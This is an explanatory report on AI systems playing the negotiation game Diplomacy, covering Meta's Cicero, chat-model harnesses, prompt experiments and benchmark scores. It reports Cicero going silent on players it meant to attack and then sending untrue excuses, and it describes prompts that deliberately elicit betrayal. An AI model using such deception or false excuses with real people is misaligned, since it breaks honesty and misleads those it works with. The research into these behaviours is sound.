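# General-purpose language models playing full-press Diplomacy, 2023 to 2025

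## What is full-press Diplomacy, and how did earlier AI systems play it?

Diplomacy is a strategy board game for seven players, set in Europe in the years before the First World War. Allan Calhamer devised it in 1954 and published it in 1959. Each player controls one of seven powers: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The game has no dice or cards, and only the draw for countries depends on luck. In full-press Diplomacy, the standard form of the game, players can exchange any messages, openly or in private, before they reveal their moves each round ("press" is the hobby's word for messages). They can promise one another anything, but no promise is binding. In no-press Diplomacy, also called gunboat, players can't exchange messages and have to infer each other's intentions from the board.

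AI researchers have used Diplomacy as a test for several decades because a good player has to plan, negotiate and judge whom to trust. Since 2023, researchers and hobbyists have also had chat models play it. These are general-purpose language models used as released, with no training on the game. To understand those experiments, readers need to know the rules and a little about Cicero, the specialised program with which Meta reached human-level play in 2022.

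### The rules

The map has 75 provinces of land and sea, and 34 of the land provinces are supply centres. Each centre a power holds supports one unit, an army or a fleet. Russia starts with four centres and four units, and every other power starts with three of each. The remaining 12 centres are empty. A power that reaches 18 centres, more than half, wins outright. Many games end sooner. The sixth edition of Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023) lets the survivors agree to share a draw, or lets the players stop at a set year or hour and give the win to whoever has the most centres.

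A game year has two rounds of movement, spring and fall. In each round the players negotiate, secretly write one order for every unit they own, then reveal all the orders at once. A unit can hold, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and a fleet at sea can also convoy an army across the water. A unit that loses its province must retreat or disband. In winter, after the fall round, the players count their centres. A power with more centres than units may build, and a power with fewer must remove the excess units. Ownership of a centre changes only after the fall round, so a unit that enters one in spring and leaves in fall does not capture it.

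### One contested province

All units are equally strong, and only one can occupy a province at a time, so a lone attacker cannot push out a lone defender. A unit can give up its own move to support another unit, including one that belongs to a different power, by adding its strength to that unit's attack or defence. Under the fifth edition of Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), two units acting together beat one that has no support.

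Suppose Russia has an army in Warsaw, a supply centre, with orders to hold. Germany orders its army in neighbouring Silesia to attack Warsaw. Austria has promised to support the attack with its army in Galicia, which also borders Warsaw. Whether the attack succeeds depends on the order Austria has secretly written.

| Austria's order to its army in Galicia | Strength of the attack | Strength of the defence | Result |
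|---|---|---|---|
| Support the German move to Warsaw | 2 | 1 | The Russian army must retreat and Germany takes Warsaw |
| Hold | 1 | 1 | Standoff: both armies stay where they are |
| Support the Russian army in Warsaw | 1 | 2 | The attack fails and both armies stay where they are |

Germany may suffer a bigger loss than the failed attack. Its army in Silesia could have gone back to cover Munich, a neighbouring German supply centre. If Austria has a second army in Bohemia and moves it into the empty Munich during a fall round, Germany loses a centre and has to disband a unit that winter, while Austria gains a centre and may build. Players call an attack on an ally who was counting on peace or help a stab.

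An attack can also fail when an ally keeps its promise. If Austria orders the promised support but a Russian army in Ukraine attacks Galicia on the same turn, the Russian attack cuts that support and the assault on Warsaw fails. Germany can tell whether Austria broke its promise or had its support cut, because everyone's orders become public. Each round also leaves a written record of what players said and what they then ordered, which makes the game useful to researchers studying promises.

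Lying is such an ordinary part of the game that Renegade Game Studios uses a lie to explain a rule about blocked units. In its diagram, the Russian player tells Germany that he will move out of Prussia, but he holds there instead. Germany has ordered an army from Berlin to Prussia and a fleet from Kiel to Berlin. Because Prussia is still occupied, the army stays in Berlin and blocks the fleet.

### Why the game is hard for programs

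A chess program looks ahead by trying a move, then the opponent's replies, then its own answers to those. In Diplomacy, all seven players commit their orders at the same time, so choosing good orders depends on guessing what the other six will order.

Diplomacy also allows a very large number of order combinations. An army in Paris at the start of the game can hold or move to any of four neighbouring provinces, which makes five choices. If each of the 22 starting units had five choices, the first turn would allow 5²², or about 2.4 quadrillion, combinations. This rough figure leaves out support orders.

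The deeper difficulty is that practising against copies of itself does not reliably teach a program to cooperate with people. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Science*, 2022) contrasts Diplomacy with games such as chess, Go and two-player poker. In a finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss, certain programs that train by self-play will, given enough computation, learn a way of playing that nobody can beat on average. That guarantee does not hold when players need to cooperate, and copies of one program can settle on conventions that suit each other but make no sense to a person. The researchers had already seen this in Diplomacy without messages, where a program trained purely by self-play was superhuman in two-player versions but did poorly at a table with several humans, because it did not behave as human allies expected.

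For a long time, Diplomacy programs either negotiated in a code or did not negotiate at all. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), early programs used hand-written reasoning rules and exchanged structured proposals for alliances, peace treaties or particular orders. Learning programs followed in 2019, when researchers trained one to imitate the moves in 150,000 human games. By 2022, the best programs for no-press Diplomacy, the version without negotiation, played at expert level.

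Trust and betrayal remain part of Diplomacy even when players cannot send messages. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' stories about surprising AI behaviour, quotes Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero. Zijlstra once played Austria in a no-press game against Diplodocus, another Meta program, which played Italy. Diplodocus entered one of his home centres early, which players often take as an act of war. It then issued a series of support orders for his units that served no tactical purpose, which he read as an offer to work together. He accepted and left himself a little open, and Diplodocus launched what he calls "a crippling attack".

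### How Cicero worked

In full press, an AI must also handle unrestricted conversation in ordinary language. Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, many of them about exact joint plans in which one wrong province name could ruin the attack. To handle this, Bakhtin and colleagues used a separate planning engine to choose the orders by searching over possible moves and predicting what the other players would do. A language model wrote messages to fit those orders.

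The language model was small by later standards, with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It had first been trained on internet text, and the researchers then trained it further on 40,408 human games from the website webDiplomacy, containing about 12.9 million messages. For each message, the model received the earlier conversation, the state of the board, recent orders and a rating of the player's skill. It also received an "intent", a list of the sender's and recipient's moves that the message was about.

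Nobody had recorded those intents, so the researchers trained another model to infer them. It learned from exchanges in which players appeared truthful, and estimated which moves each message referred to. Using the orders that players eventually gave would have been misleading, because the sender might have been lying or might have changed plans later in the conversation. On a small test set, the estimates matched the content of the messages 97% of the time, against 77% for a simpler method. The language model learned from these estimates to write messages that matched the moves it received as input.

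During a game, Cicero went through the following cycle:

1. An imitation model, trained on human games, estimated what each player would probably order, given the board and the conversation so far.
2. The planning engine adjusted those estimates towards moves that would benefit each player, and then picked the orders that did best for Cicero against them.
3. The engine passed an intent to the language model. It contained Cicero's own planned orders and, out of the orders the recipient might plausibly give, the ones most useful to Cicero.
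4. The language model wrote several candidate messages.
5. Filters threw out the bad candidates, and Cicero sent one of those that remained, if any did.

Every message sent or received started the planning again. When time ran out, Cicero submitted its latest plan.

Step 2 contains the main mathematical idea. The engine treats each player *i* as if that player wanted to maximise

U = u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

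where π is the player's policy (a probability for each possible set of orders) and u(π) is the value the player can expect from it, given what everyone else does. The term τ is the policy that the imitation model predicts. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π strays from τ, and λ sets the price of straying. With a large λ the engine expects people to play as people usually do in that position. With a small λ it expects them to do whatever serves them best.

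Messages affect this calculation through τ. When England promises to withdraw, the imitation model raises the probability of a withdrawal, and the engine lowers it again if England would profit from staying, so Cicero didn't need a separate lie detector. The engine used a much smaller λ for Cicero's own orders than for the other players', so the conversation influenced its predictions of their moves more than its choice of its own.

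The filters were designed to catch language models' mistakes. A group of 16 classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense in a test on 362 expert-labelled messages. Another filter removed messages that contradicted the intent. A third estimated how each candidate message would change the other players' behaviour and blocked those that would hurt Cicero, for example by telling a neighbour which of his provinces Cicero was about to attack.

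Experts rated unfiltered messages written for 126 game situations, which gives some idea of how much the rest of the system contributed. When the language model saw only the conversation, 62% of its messages were consistent with the board. Adding the state of the board raised this to 84%, and adding the intents as well raised it to 87%. The share that experts called high quality rose from 21% to 29% and then to 37%. All three versions of the model had been trained on Diplomacy conversations.

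### Cicero against human players

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Games stopped at the end of the game year 1908, and each player's share of the points was proportional to the square of the number of centres they held. Seven equal players would average about 14%. Cicero averaged 25.8%, and its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played five or more.

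The opponents in those games did not know that they were facing a program. The researchers withheld this because some players in earlier no-press experiments had tried to identify the bot in order to attack it. One player voiced a suspicion about one of Cicero's accounts after a game, but nobody exposed it. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the short turns helped to hide Cicero's mistakes, and they acknowledge that it considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves. It had no model of how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

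The league results did not show how much of this success came from talking. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to find out in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They first ran 180 games in which Cicero played all seven powers. In each game, three randomly chosen powers could send messages and the other four played in silence. In a third of the games the three powers used full natural language, in another third only their messages about game actions got through, and in the rest they sent random messages from old games.

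The content of the messages made almost no difference. The best condition, which let through only messages about game actions, added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. The interval is wide enough to allow a modest benefit from messages, and every player used the same planning engine, which may have left less to settle through discussion. Cicero could well do worse against humans if it sent no messages, but the researchers did not test that.

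They also ran 24 games with people, with humans in 69 seats and Cicero in the other 99. This time the players knew that a bot was in the game. They entered their planned moves before negotiations began and marked each message they sent or received as truthful or a lie. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Equal skill would have given it about 14 wins, because it held well over half of the seats. The averages for individual powers also favour Cicero. As Austria, it finished with an average of 7.9 centres, compared with 1.0 for humans, though as Italy the two were nearly level, at 4.1 and 3.9.

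The planned moves made it possible to measure persuasion. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if a player ended up ordering a move that someone had suggested and that was not in the player's original plan. Humans and Cicero made such attempts in about 8% of their messages, with different success:

| Who was persuading whom | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Human persuading human | 21.1% |
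| Human persuading Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero persuading human | 10.9% |
| Cicero persuading Cicero | 7.0% |

Cicero was about half as persuasive as a person when talking to humans. Some of that gap may exist because players recognized Cicero as a bot and were wary of it. They got better at spotting bots during the game. On a scale where 1 means finding every bot and accusing no human, they averaged 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 by the end. They also marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, twice the rate for messages from other humans.

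That suspicion was mostly misplaced, at least for promised moves. An automatic detector found a broken commitment in 0.76% of the messages that Cicero sent to humans, compared with 1.5% of those that humans sent to one another. Most messages contain no promise, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often promises were broken. Also, only about half of the breaches the detector flagged were real. The difference between Cicero and humans is therefore only suggestive.

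Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins by strategy and has not mastered communication. The evidence supports this fairly well for Cicero, but communication may still matter in Diplomacy generally. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label messages from human games on webDiplomacy for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. All eight were positively correlated with gaining supply centres. The strongest correlation, for discussing moves, was a modest 0.24, and it may arise partly because players who are doing well have more to discuss.

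### What Cicero did when honesty was costly

Even if Cicero seldom announced one move and played another, it still had to attack players it had been talking to. Zijlstra, one expert who worked on the system, says in Dharna and colleagues that once Cicero had settled on a plan a player would dislike, "it just wouldn't message that player". The language model produced candidate messages that were honest about the plan, and the filter for strategic value rejected all of them. The same thing sometimes happened when an ally turned down Cicero's proposal and suggested something worse for Cicero.

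On the next turn Cicero often opened with an apology, such as that it had not seen the message in time. Zijlstra presumes it learned this from the training games, where people often say such things after a silence. Players tended to accept the excuse and keep cooperating unless Cicero had already used it on them. The excuse was untrue, and the design did little to prevent it, because intents tied messages to moves and an excuse for not replying contains no move. People disagree about whether a program that behaves like this should be called honest.

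Cicero's planning engine decided what to do, and its language model put the plan into words. Other programs checked the wording before anyone read it. A general-purpose chat model has no planning engine and has not trained on thousands of games with messages matched to moves. It has to read the board, guess what six rivals will order, choose its own orders and negotiate. In 2023, researchers began to study how such models play.

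## How does a chat model play a whole game?

A chat model reads and writes text, so to play Diplomacy it needs other software, called a harness, to describe the board, deliver its messages and turn its answers into orders. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents a harness that lets any chat model play full-press Diplomacy without training on the game. It uses an open-source program to apply the rules and work out the result of each round of orders. Models with 24 billion parameters, small enough to run on consumer hardware, can finish a game for about $1.

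The first version of AI Diplomacy barely worked, according to Duffy's *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work* (2025). It gave the models tables of every territory, unit and possible move, in lists that grew longer each turn. Games froze partway through, and the models took seemingly random actions, many of them illegal. When Samuel Paech, a collaborator, asked, "Could you play the game given this context?", Duffy thought the answer was obviously no. The team rewrote the description of the game in plain text, with clear summaries of who controlled what, which territories connected and which moves mattered at that moment.

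### Turning the board into text

The harness now writes an entry for each of a player's units. Duffy and colleagues give the example of Russia's fleet in Sevastopol, in what appears to be the opening position. The entry contains:

- the provinces the fleet can enter, which are Armenia, Rumania and the Black Sea
- the nearest foreign units, all of them Turkish
- nearby supply centres that Russia does not hold, such as Ankara and Constantinople
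- a route to each of those units and centres
- other units that could support each of the fleet's moves.

The harness works out routes separately for armies and fleets, because an army cannot cross water without a convoy. A model playing Russia can use the information about support to see whom to ask for help in negotiations. For example, the Turkish fleet in Ankara could support a move into the Black Sea, and the Austrian army in Budapest could support a move into Rumania.

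Along with these entries, the model receives the location of every unit, the owner of every supply centre, recent orders and their results, and the year the game will stop. It also gets back its goals, its notes and its opinions of the other players.

The printed examples contain some mistakes. The Sevastopol entry leaves Rumania out of its list of nearby supply centres, although Rumania is an unowned centre next to the fleet. Another entry, for an Italian army in Venice, wrongly treats Tyrolia as a supply centre and gives a needlessly long route to Vienna. The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence later published a revised version of the paper, *Democratizing Diplomacy* by Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), which drops the route to Vienna but still has the mistake about Tyrolia. These may be slips in preparing the figures. If the software makes them, some moves that look like poor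 strategy may come from bad information.

### Negotiating and taking notes

Once the models have the description, they negotiate. They all write at the same time, and each can send private messages to particular powers or a global message to everyone. The researchers ask each model to answer pending messages first and to send several messages if possible.

Duffy and colleagues compared models in a set of benchmark games with three rounds of messages before each set of orders. If Russia proposed a plan in the first round, Austria could answer in the second and Russia could confirm in the third. Nobody could reply to a third-round message before orders were due. In the project's public games, each power could send up to five messages per negotiation phase, according to Every, the online publication that Duffy writes for.

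The model then writes a private summary of the negotiations, covering what the players agreed, its plans and its current goals. It also rates each of the other powers as an enemy, unfriendly, neutral, friendly or an ally. The harness converts these ratings to a scale from −2 to 2. Duffy says the team added the ratings and a private diary after asking what else people keep in mind when they play. The model uses the diary to set out its goals and reflect on past moves and negotiations.

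The instructions for the summary tell the model to list the moves it has agreed to and "whether you intend to fulfil them". Researchers studying promises can therefore compare what a model wrote to another player, what it privately wrote that it would do, and what it ordered. However, the question also raises the possibility of breaking an agreement just before the model writes its orders, so the model might break one it would otherwise have kept.

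The summary also has to serve as memory. The instructions tell the model that it will not see the full negotiations when it writes its orders, so it must pass on anything important to its "future self". If the model leaves a promise out of the summary, it could later break that promise by accident. This may not happen often, since the standard description of the game includes a space for the current round's messages.

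### Writing the orders

The model first explains its reasoning in ordinary text, then lists its orders in a fixed format that the harness can read. The orders must use standard Diplomacy notation, in which "A PAR-PIC" moves the army in Paris to Picardy. Duffy reports learning from the project that step-by-step reasoning greatly reduces made-up facts and that requiring structured output makes models perform worse. Letting the model reason freely before it fills in the format is one way to address both problems.

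Duffy and colleagues say that the harness lists all legal moves, but according to the instructions for writing orders, the list covers only a unit's own moves and its support for other units of the same power. The model has to work out possible support for other powers' units from the map.

This makes it harder to help an ally than to help oneself. Suppose Russia asks Austria to support its fleet's move into Rumania. The exact order Austria needs to give, "A BUD S F SEV - RUM", is in Russia's description of the board but not in Austria's list of possible orders. The model playing Austria has to write the order itself, unless Russia included it in a message.

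If the model takes longer than 30 seconds, gives an answer that the harness can't read or submits an invalid order, the harness asks again. If that fails too, the unit holds or, during negotiation, the model sends no message. In the benchmark, the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of orders, depending on the model. When an Austrian army holds instead of giving promised support, the other players can't tell whether Austria made a notation error or decided to break its promise.

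### What the harness does for the model

Chat models in these games have no planning engine, but they still get a lot of help. The table compares the harness with Cicero.

| Task | Cicero | Chat model in the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Find legal orders | Planning engine considers them in its search | Harness lists them, except support for other powers' units |
| Find nearby threats and targets | Planning engine takes them into account in its search | Harness lists them, with routes |
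| Remember earlier events | Software supplies past messages and recent orders | Model writes notes, and the harness gives them back |
| Predict what other powers will order | Imitation model and planning engine | Model |
| Choose targets and decide when to attack | Planning engine | Model |
| Check that a message is sensible and safe to send | Filters | No separate check |

Without this help, a model would have to remember how 75 provinces connect, work out which ones each unit can reach and keep track of dozens of earlier agreements. Many failures would then come from misremembering the map. The harness removes much of that difficulty so the games can test how well models negotiate and plan.

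The remaining decisions are difficult. The Sevastopol entry shows that a fleet can reach Constantinople through the Black Sea, but not whether the Turkish fleet in Ankara will try to enter the Black Sea on the same turn. If both fleets move there without support, neither gets in. Russia could ask Turkey to stay out, but would then have to decide whether to believe the answer. Cicero's planning engine calculated such predictions, but a chat model has to reason about them in words.

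### Instructions to attack

The harness also gives each model a goal and advice through the system prompt, the text that sets out the model's role before the game begins. In it, the researchers tell the model to "achieve world domination by controlling 18 supply centers", to "expand aggressively" and to avoid passive hold orders. The instructions for writing orders repeat that a model needs 18 centres to win and that holds are usually a waste. Neither set of instructions mentions that the surviving players can agree to share a draw.

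Duffy and colleagues include this system prompt among their baseline prompts, which they kept simple, with minimal instruction, to see how models behave "out-of-the-box". The prompts are short but not neutral about how to play, which makes it harder to tell how much of a model's aggression would appear without them. In an ethics statement added to the 2026 version, they acknowledge that their framework "intentionally elicits" strategic behaviour, including betrayal.

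The researchers encouraged attacks because the models held their positions far too often in early games, perhaps having seen little about Diplomacy strategy in training. A power that only holds cannot capture supply centres, so it cannot win. The researchers rewrote the prompt three times, making it more forceful each time, and measured the effect on Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral AI.

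| Prompt | Main message | Share of Mistral-Small's orders that were holds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | 58.9% |
| Version 1 | Support your own attacks first and your allies' moves second | 45.8% |
| Version 2 | Nearly every hold wastes a turn, and even a failed attack forces an enemy to defend | 40.8% |
| Version 3 | Holding never wins, and you must plan to capture at least one centre | 24.1% |

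With version 3, moves made up 66.1% of Mistral-Small's orders. That leaves just under 10% for everything else, including support.

Fewer holds do not necessarily mean better play, because a unit sometimes should stay where it is to guard a supply centre. The claim in version 3 that holds have a "0% win rate" is an exaggeration meant to motivate the model. The results of whole games are better evidence. Devstral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral AI, won 3 of 10 games as France with the baseline prompt and 9 of 10 with version 3. It also captured nearly twice as many supply centres with version 3. If the prompt had made no difference, a gap in wins at least this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Ten games per prompt are too few to say how big the improvement was.

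The success rate of moves also rose with each new version across all the models tested, and with version 3 Mistral-Small's success rate for support orders rose by 18%. This is somewhat surprising, since a model that attacks more often might meet more opposition. Version 3 also added examples of support orders and made the model state how many centres it would capture, so the experiment can't show whether the improvement came from the aggressive tone, the examples or the stated target.

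Larger models varied in their response to prompting. Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*, by Duffy (August 2025), describes how an aggressive prompt turned OpenAI's GPT-5 from an easy target into a strong player. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was already strong with the baseline prompt. A ranking based only on the baseline prompt would therefore understate GPT-5's ability, while one based on the aggressive prompt would partly measure how well each model responds to prompting.

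### Replaying one moment

Testing prompts with whole games is slow and expensive. With seven surviving powers and three rounds of negotiation, every movement round takes at least 35 requests to a model, because each power has to write three sets of messages, a summary and its orders. A game from 1901 to 1930 has 60 movement rounds, so it takes more than 2,000 requests if all seven powers survive. The results also vary a lot from game to game, since a single early capture can affect the rest of the game.

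Duffy and colleagues developed a cheaper method called Critical State Analysis. They save a game at an important moment and replay that one phase 30 to 120 times. Then they change one thing, such as a sentence in the prompt, and replay it the same number of times. Chat models don't give the same answer every time, so the replays show how often each kind of result occurs. Because everything else about the position is the same, the researchers can attribute a consistent difference to the change.

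Replaying from a saved position uses about one eightieth of the tokens (the pieces of text that models process and providers charge for) needed to play the same number of whole games to 1930. An experiment with 120 replays can cost less than $10. Researchers can also edit the saved position to create a situation that is rare in ordinary play. Duffy and colleagues did this in an experiment on persuasion, where every other power started as Turkey's enemy.

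Each replay in Critical State Analysis stops after one phase, so it can miss later effects. A prompt that helps a model capture a centre in spring may also lose it an ally that it needs two years later, and the replays would show only the capture. Results also depend on the moment chosen, since a change that helps in a crowded late-game position might do nothing in the opening. The method is good for finding promising changes quickly, but full games are needed to confirm that they help a model win.

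### Reducing failed orders

The researchers used this method to look for ways to prevent failed orders. They chose Devstral-Small to play all seven powers because it made many mistakes and so had the most room to improve. They had noticed that orders failed more often as the prompt got longer, and the prompt grows as a power gains units. In the benchmark, too, most models made more invalid orders per phase when they controlled more units, though the number barely rose for OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro.

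Three changes to the prompt gave a significant improvement:

- **Adding a short list of possible moves.** The prompt already contained these moves among the detailed information about each unit. Repeating them in a separate list, without the details, led to more successful orders.
- **Explaining support and giving 12 worked examples.** More orders succeeded overall, but the explanation hardly helped with support orders themselves. Most of the improvement was in ordinary moves.
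- **Leaving out earlier orders.** The researchers had noticed that models were influenced by the orders from previous rounds. With the history removed from the prompt for writing orders, the success rate clearly improved.

Combining all three gave the best results. Adding the short list helped even though it made the prompt longer, so prompt length is not the whole problem. The list probably made the moves easier for the model to find.

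Without the order history, which is the public record of who kept their promises, a model writing its orders has to rely on its diary and its ratings of the other players. If it failed to note that an ally had attacked it, it might trust that ally again. The replays covered only one phase, so they could not have revealed many mistakes of this kind.

The success rate is also a rough measure of how well a model understands the rules, since other units can make a legal order fail. When one model plays all seven powers, a new prompt changes how both the attackers and the defenders behave, so some of the improvement may have come from units getting in each other's way less often.

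### A later version of the harness

In more recent work, models have to look up information for themselves. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which the model plays by calling tools, which are commands that the software carries out. The model has tools for viewing the board, listing legal orders, reading the rules, sending messages, reading and writing the diary, submitting orders, and ending the phase. It can take up to 40 turns in each phase.

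In the 2025 harness, every prompt for writing orders included a list of possible moves and recent diary entries. A model that has to request this information through tools may write its orders without seeing the list, or forget what it promised because it didn't open its diary.

Yan and colleagues used this setup to train Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, rewarding it mainly for gaining supply centres. The training cost about $30,000, and the result was no longer a general-purpose chat model as released. They also studied how the model's behaviour changed during training and used what they learned to extend the system prompt of a model without this training, whose score rose by 14.2%.

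## How well do chat models play without a planning engine?

By the middle of 2025, the best chat models could expand steadily against weaker ones, though they still wrote many illegal orders. It is much less clear how they would do against good human players, because researchers have mostly tested chat models against one another. The largest set of comparable scores comes from the benchmark Duffy and colleagues ran with their harness in 2025.

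### The benchmark and its score

The tested model always plays France, and six copies of Devstral-Small play the other powers. Keeping the country and opponents the same removes some of the luck. Each model plays 20 games, with three rounds of negotiation before every set of orders. A game stops in 1925 if nobody has won by then. The models get the baseline prompt, without the rewrites that helped Devstral-Small win more often. Testing one model costs from $15 for Mistral-Small to $250 for OpenAI's o3.

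The researchers turn each game into one number, the Game Score:

Game Score = Y_alive + SC + W × (Y_max − Y_win)

Y_alive is the year the model lost its last supply centre, or the final year if it survived. SC is the number of centres it held at that point. W is 1 if the model won and 0 if it didn't. Y_max is the final year, and Y_win is the year of the win.

Duffy and colleagues must have counted years from 1900, so that surviving to 1925 is worth 25 points. They don't say this, but calendar years would give scores above 1,900, and the published averages lie between 29 and 42. With years counted from 1900, some possible games would score as follows.

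| What happens to France | Calculation | Game Score |
|---|---|---|
| Survives to 1925 with 16 centres | 25 + 16 | 41 |
| Survives to 1925 with its starting three centres | 25 + 3 | 28 |
| Loses its last centre in 1910 | 10 + 0 | 10 |
| Wins in 1925 with 18 centres | 25 + 18 + 0 | 43 |
| Wins in 1915 with 18 centres | 25 + 18 + 10 | 53 |

The score rewards survival heavily. A late win earns only two points more than finishing with 16 centres, while a model eliminated in 1910 scores at least 16 points less than one that keeps a single centre. This fits poorly with the instructions, which are to control 18 centres and include the line "Nothing else will do". A model may therefore lose points by taking risks to follow its instructions.

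Models with very different records can also have the same average score. A model that wins in 1915 and then survives a second game with four centres averages 41, as does a model that finishes both games with 16 centres.

### The scores

The table shows the published averages and each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer.

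| Model | Developer | Game Score | Arena rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | 41.2 ± 3.1 | 1451 |
| Kimi-K2 | Moonshot AI | 40.6 ± 3.7 | 1420 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 39.5 ± 2.7 | 1409 |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 39.1 ± 2.6 | 1396 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Meta | 39.0 ± 2.8 | 1330 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Meta | 38.1 ± 2.5 | 1316 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 1397 |
| Command A | Cohere | 32.8 ± 1.3 | 1345 |
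| GPT-4.1 nano | OpenAI | 32.3 ± 1.1 | 1319 |
| Qwen3-30B | Alibaba | 31.6 ± 1.3 | 1329 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | Mistral AI | 31.1 ± 1.1 | 1349 |
| gemma-3-12b | Google | 29.4 ± 1.0 | 1340 |

The intervals of the top six models all overlap, so the table doesn't establish which of them is best. It does separate them from the bottom five, whose intervals all lie lower. Qwen3-235B falls between the two groups. o3 and Kimi-K2 score almost the same here, although o3 is clearly ahead when the same games are played without messages.

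Subtracting the 25 points for survival gives a rough estimate of each model's territory. If every game had ended in survival without a win, o3, the strongest model, would have averaged about 16 centres, and gemma-3-12b, the weakest, between four and five. An equal share of the board is just under five, so gemma-3-12b held about an average share and o3 more than three times as much. Wins and eliminations make these figures inexact.

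The 25 points in the formula also account for much of the closeness between the models' scores. o3's score is only 40% higher than gemma-3-12b's, but its estimated number of centres is nearly four times as high. This weakens Duffy and colleagues' suggestion that strategic reasoning may level off in fairly small models, which they base on models differing less in Diplomacy than on ordinary language benchmarks.

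### Do larger models play better?

Duffy and colleagues report that larger models play better. They also find a correlation of 0.651 between Game Scores and Arena ratings. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 12 models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.89.

The correlation between Arena ratings and Diplomacy scores comes mostly from the difference between two groups. The five models with Arena ratings above 1390 average 39.2 in Diplomacy, and the seven with ratings below 1350 average 33.5. Within the lower group, the ratings predict the scores poorly. Llama-3.3-70B has the lowest rating in the table but outscores six other models, including Qwen3-235B.

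Arena ratings measure how much people like a model's answers, so they are not direct evidence of its size. Some developers do not publish their models' sizes, and the paper's size classes are confusing. The paper lists Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash together as medium-sized, but calls Gemini the larger of the two when discussing broken promises.

Five models have published names that include their size in billions of parameters, which allows a more direct check:

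| Size in billions of parameters | Model | Game Score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | gemma-3-12b | 29.4 |
| 24 | Mistral-Small-3.2 | 31.1 |
| 30 | Qwen3-30B | 31.6 |
| 70 | Llama-3.3-70B | 38.1 |
| 235 | Qwen3-235B | 35.4 |

The scores rise with size except at the top, where Llama-3.3-70B beats a model more than three times as large. Their intervals overlap, so the reversal could be due to chance. The two Qwen3 models offer the best comparison because they belong to the same family. The larger scored 3.8 points more, and their intervals don't overlap. Size probably helps, but the benchmark can't separate its effect from differences in how developers trained their models.

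In the 2026 version of the paper, Duffy and colleagues add that strategic reasoning emerges only above certain capacity thresholds. The scores are weak evidence for this. A gap separates the lower and upper groups, but the benchmark includes few models of known size near it, and even the lowest-scoring model could finish its games.

### Weak orders and weak opponents

Part of the difference between models comes from basic control of their units. At the benchmark's error rates of 6% to 14%, a power with ten units would lose about one order per round. Unlike most models, o3 barely made more errors as it gained units, which gives it an advantage late in the game, when a successful power has the most orders to write.

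Even when the models' orders were legal, they could be poor. Duffy and colleagues found that many models, especially smaller ones, ordered their units to hold more than half the time. Support and convoy orders were rare except among large models such as o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek's models. Only about half of the orders to support a move succeeded. Some failed because an enemy cut the support or dislodged the supporting unit. Others were legal but had no effect, as when the supported unit does something else.

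If the error-prone Devstral-Small played like other small models, France faced six opponents that often left their units in place. A high score therefore shows that a model can exploit weak play, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle six players who coordinate against it. The table also has no score for Devstral-Small playing France, which would show how well a model does in that seat against equal opponents.

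The choice of country also limits the results. France has few close neighbours at the start, and in the all-Cicero games described earlier it finished with 2.8 more centres than Russia. A model that does well as France might struggle as Austria, which has rivals on several sides. Duffy and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one power, stopped the games at 1925 and allowed only three rounds of negotiation. They suggest adding human opponents in future work.

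### A simpler test against powers that never move

An earlier benchmark, *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, March 2025), tested models on planning puzzles, board games, the cooperative card game Hanabi and Diplomacy. Before the full Diplomacy games, each model took a test of basic skill in which it played France, without negotiation, against six powers that never moved or built units. It had 20 game years to win.

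France starts with three centres and can take the 12 that nobody owns unopposed, for a total of 15. An enemy unit occupies each of the other 19. To win, France has to dislodge at least three of those units. Two French units working together can dislodge any of them because the defenders never support one another.

| Player | Centres at the end | Years needed to win |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 20 | 7 |
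| Human | 20 | 8 |
| o1 | 18 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 19 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | No win |
| GPT-4-turbo | 14 | No win |
| o3-mini | 13 | No win |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 | No win |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9 | No win |
| o1-mini | 8 | No win |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | No win |

Only three of the ten models won. Six finished with 14 centres or fewer, a total France could have reached without dislodging any units. Each player has a single result, so small differences mean little, and o1-preview's one-year lead over the human is not evidence that it plays better. The human result still shows how easy the task is for a person.

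Yao and colleagues also asked the models questions about the board. Nearly all the models could say where units were and which provinces were next to each other. They did much worse at working out which provinces a power could attack and how many units it would need, which requires combining several facts. A model has to do this to take an occupied centre.

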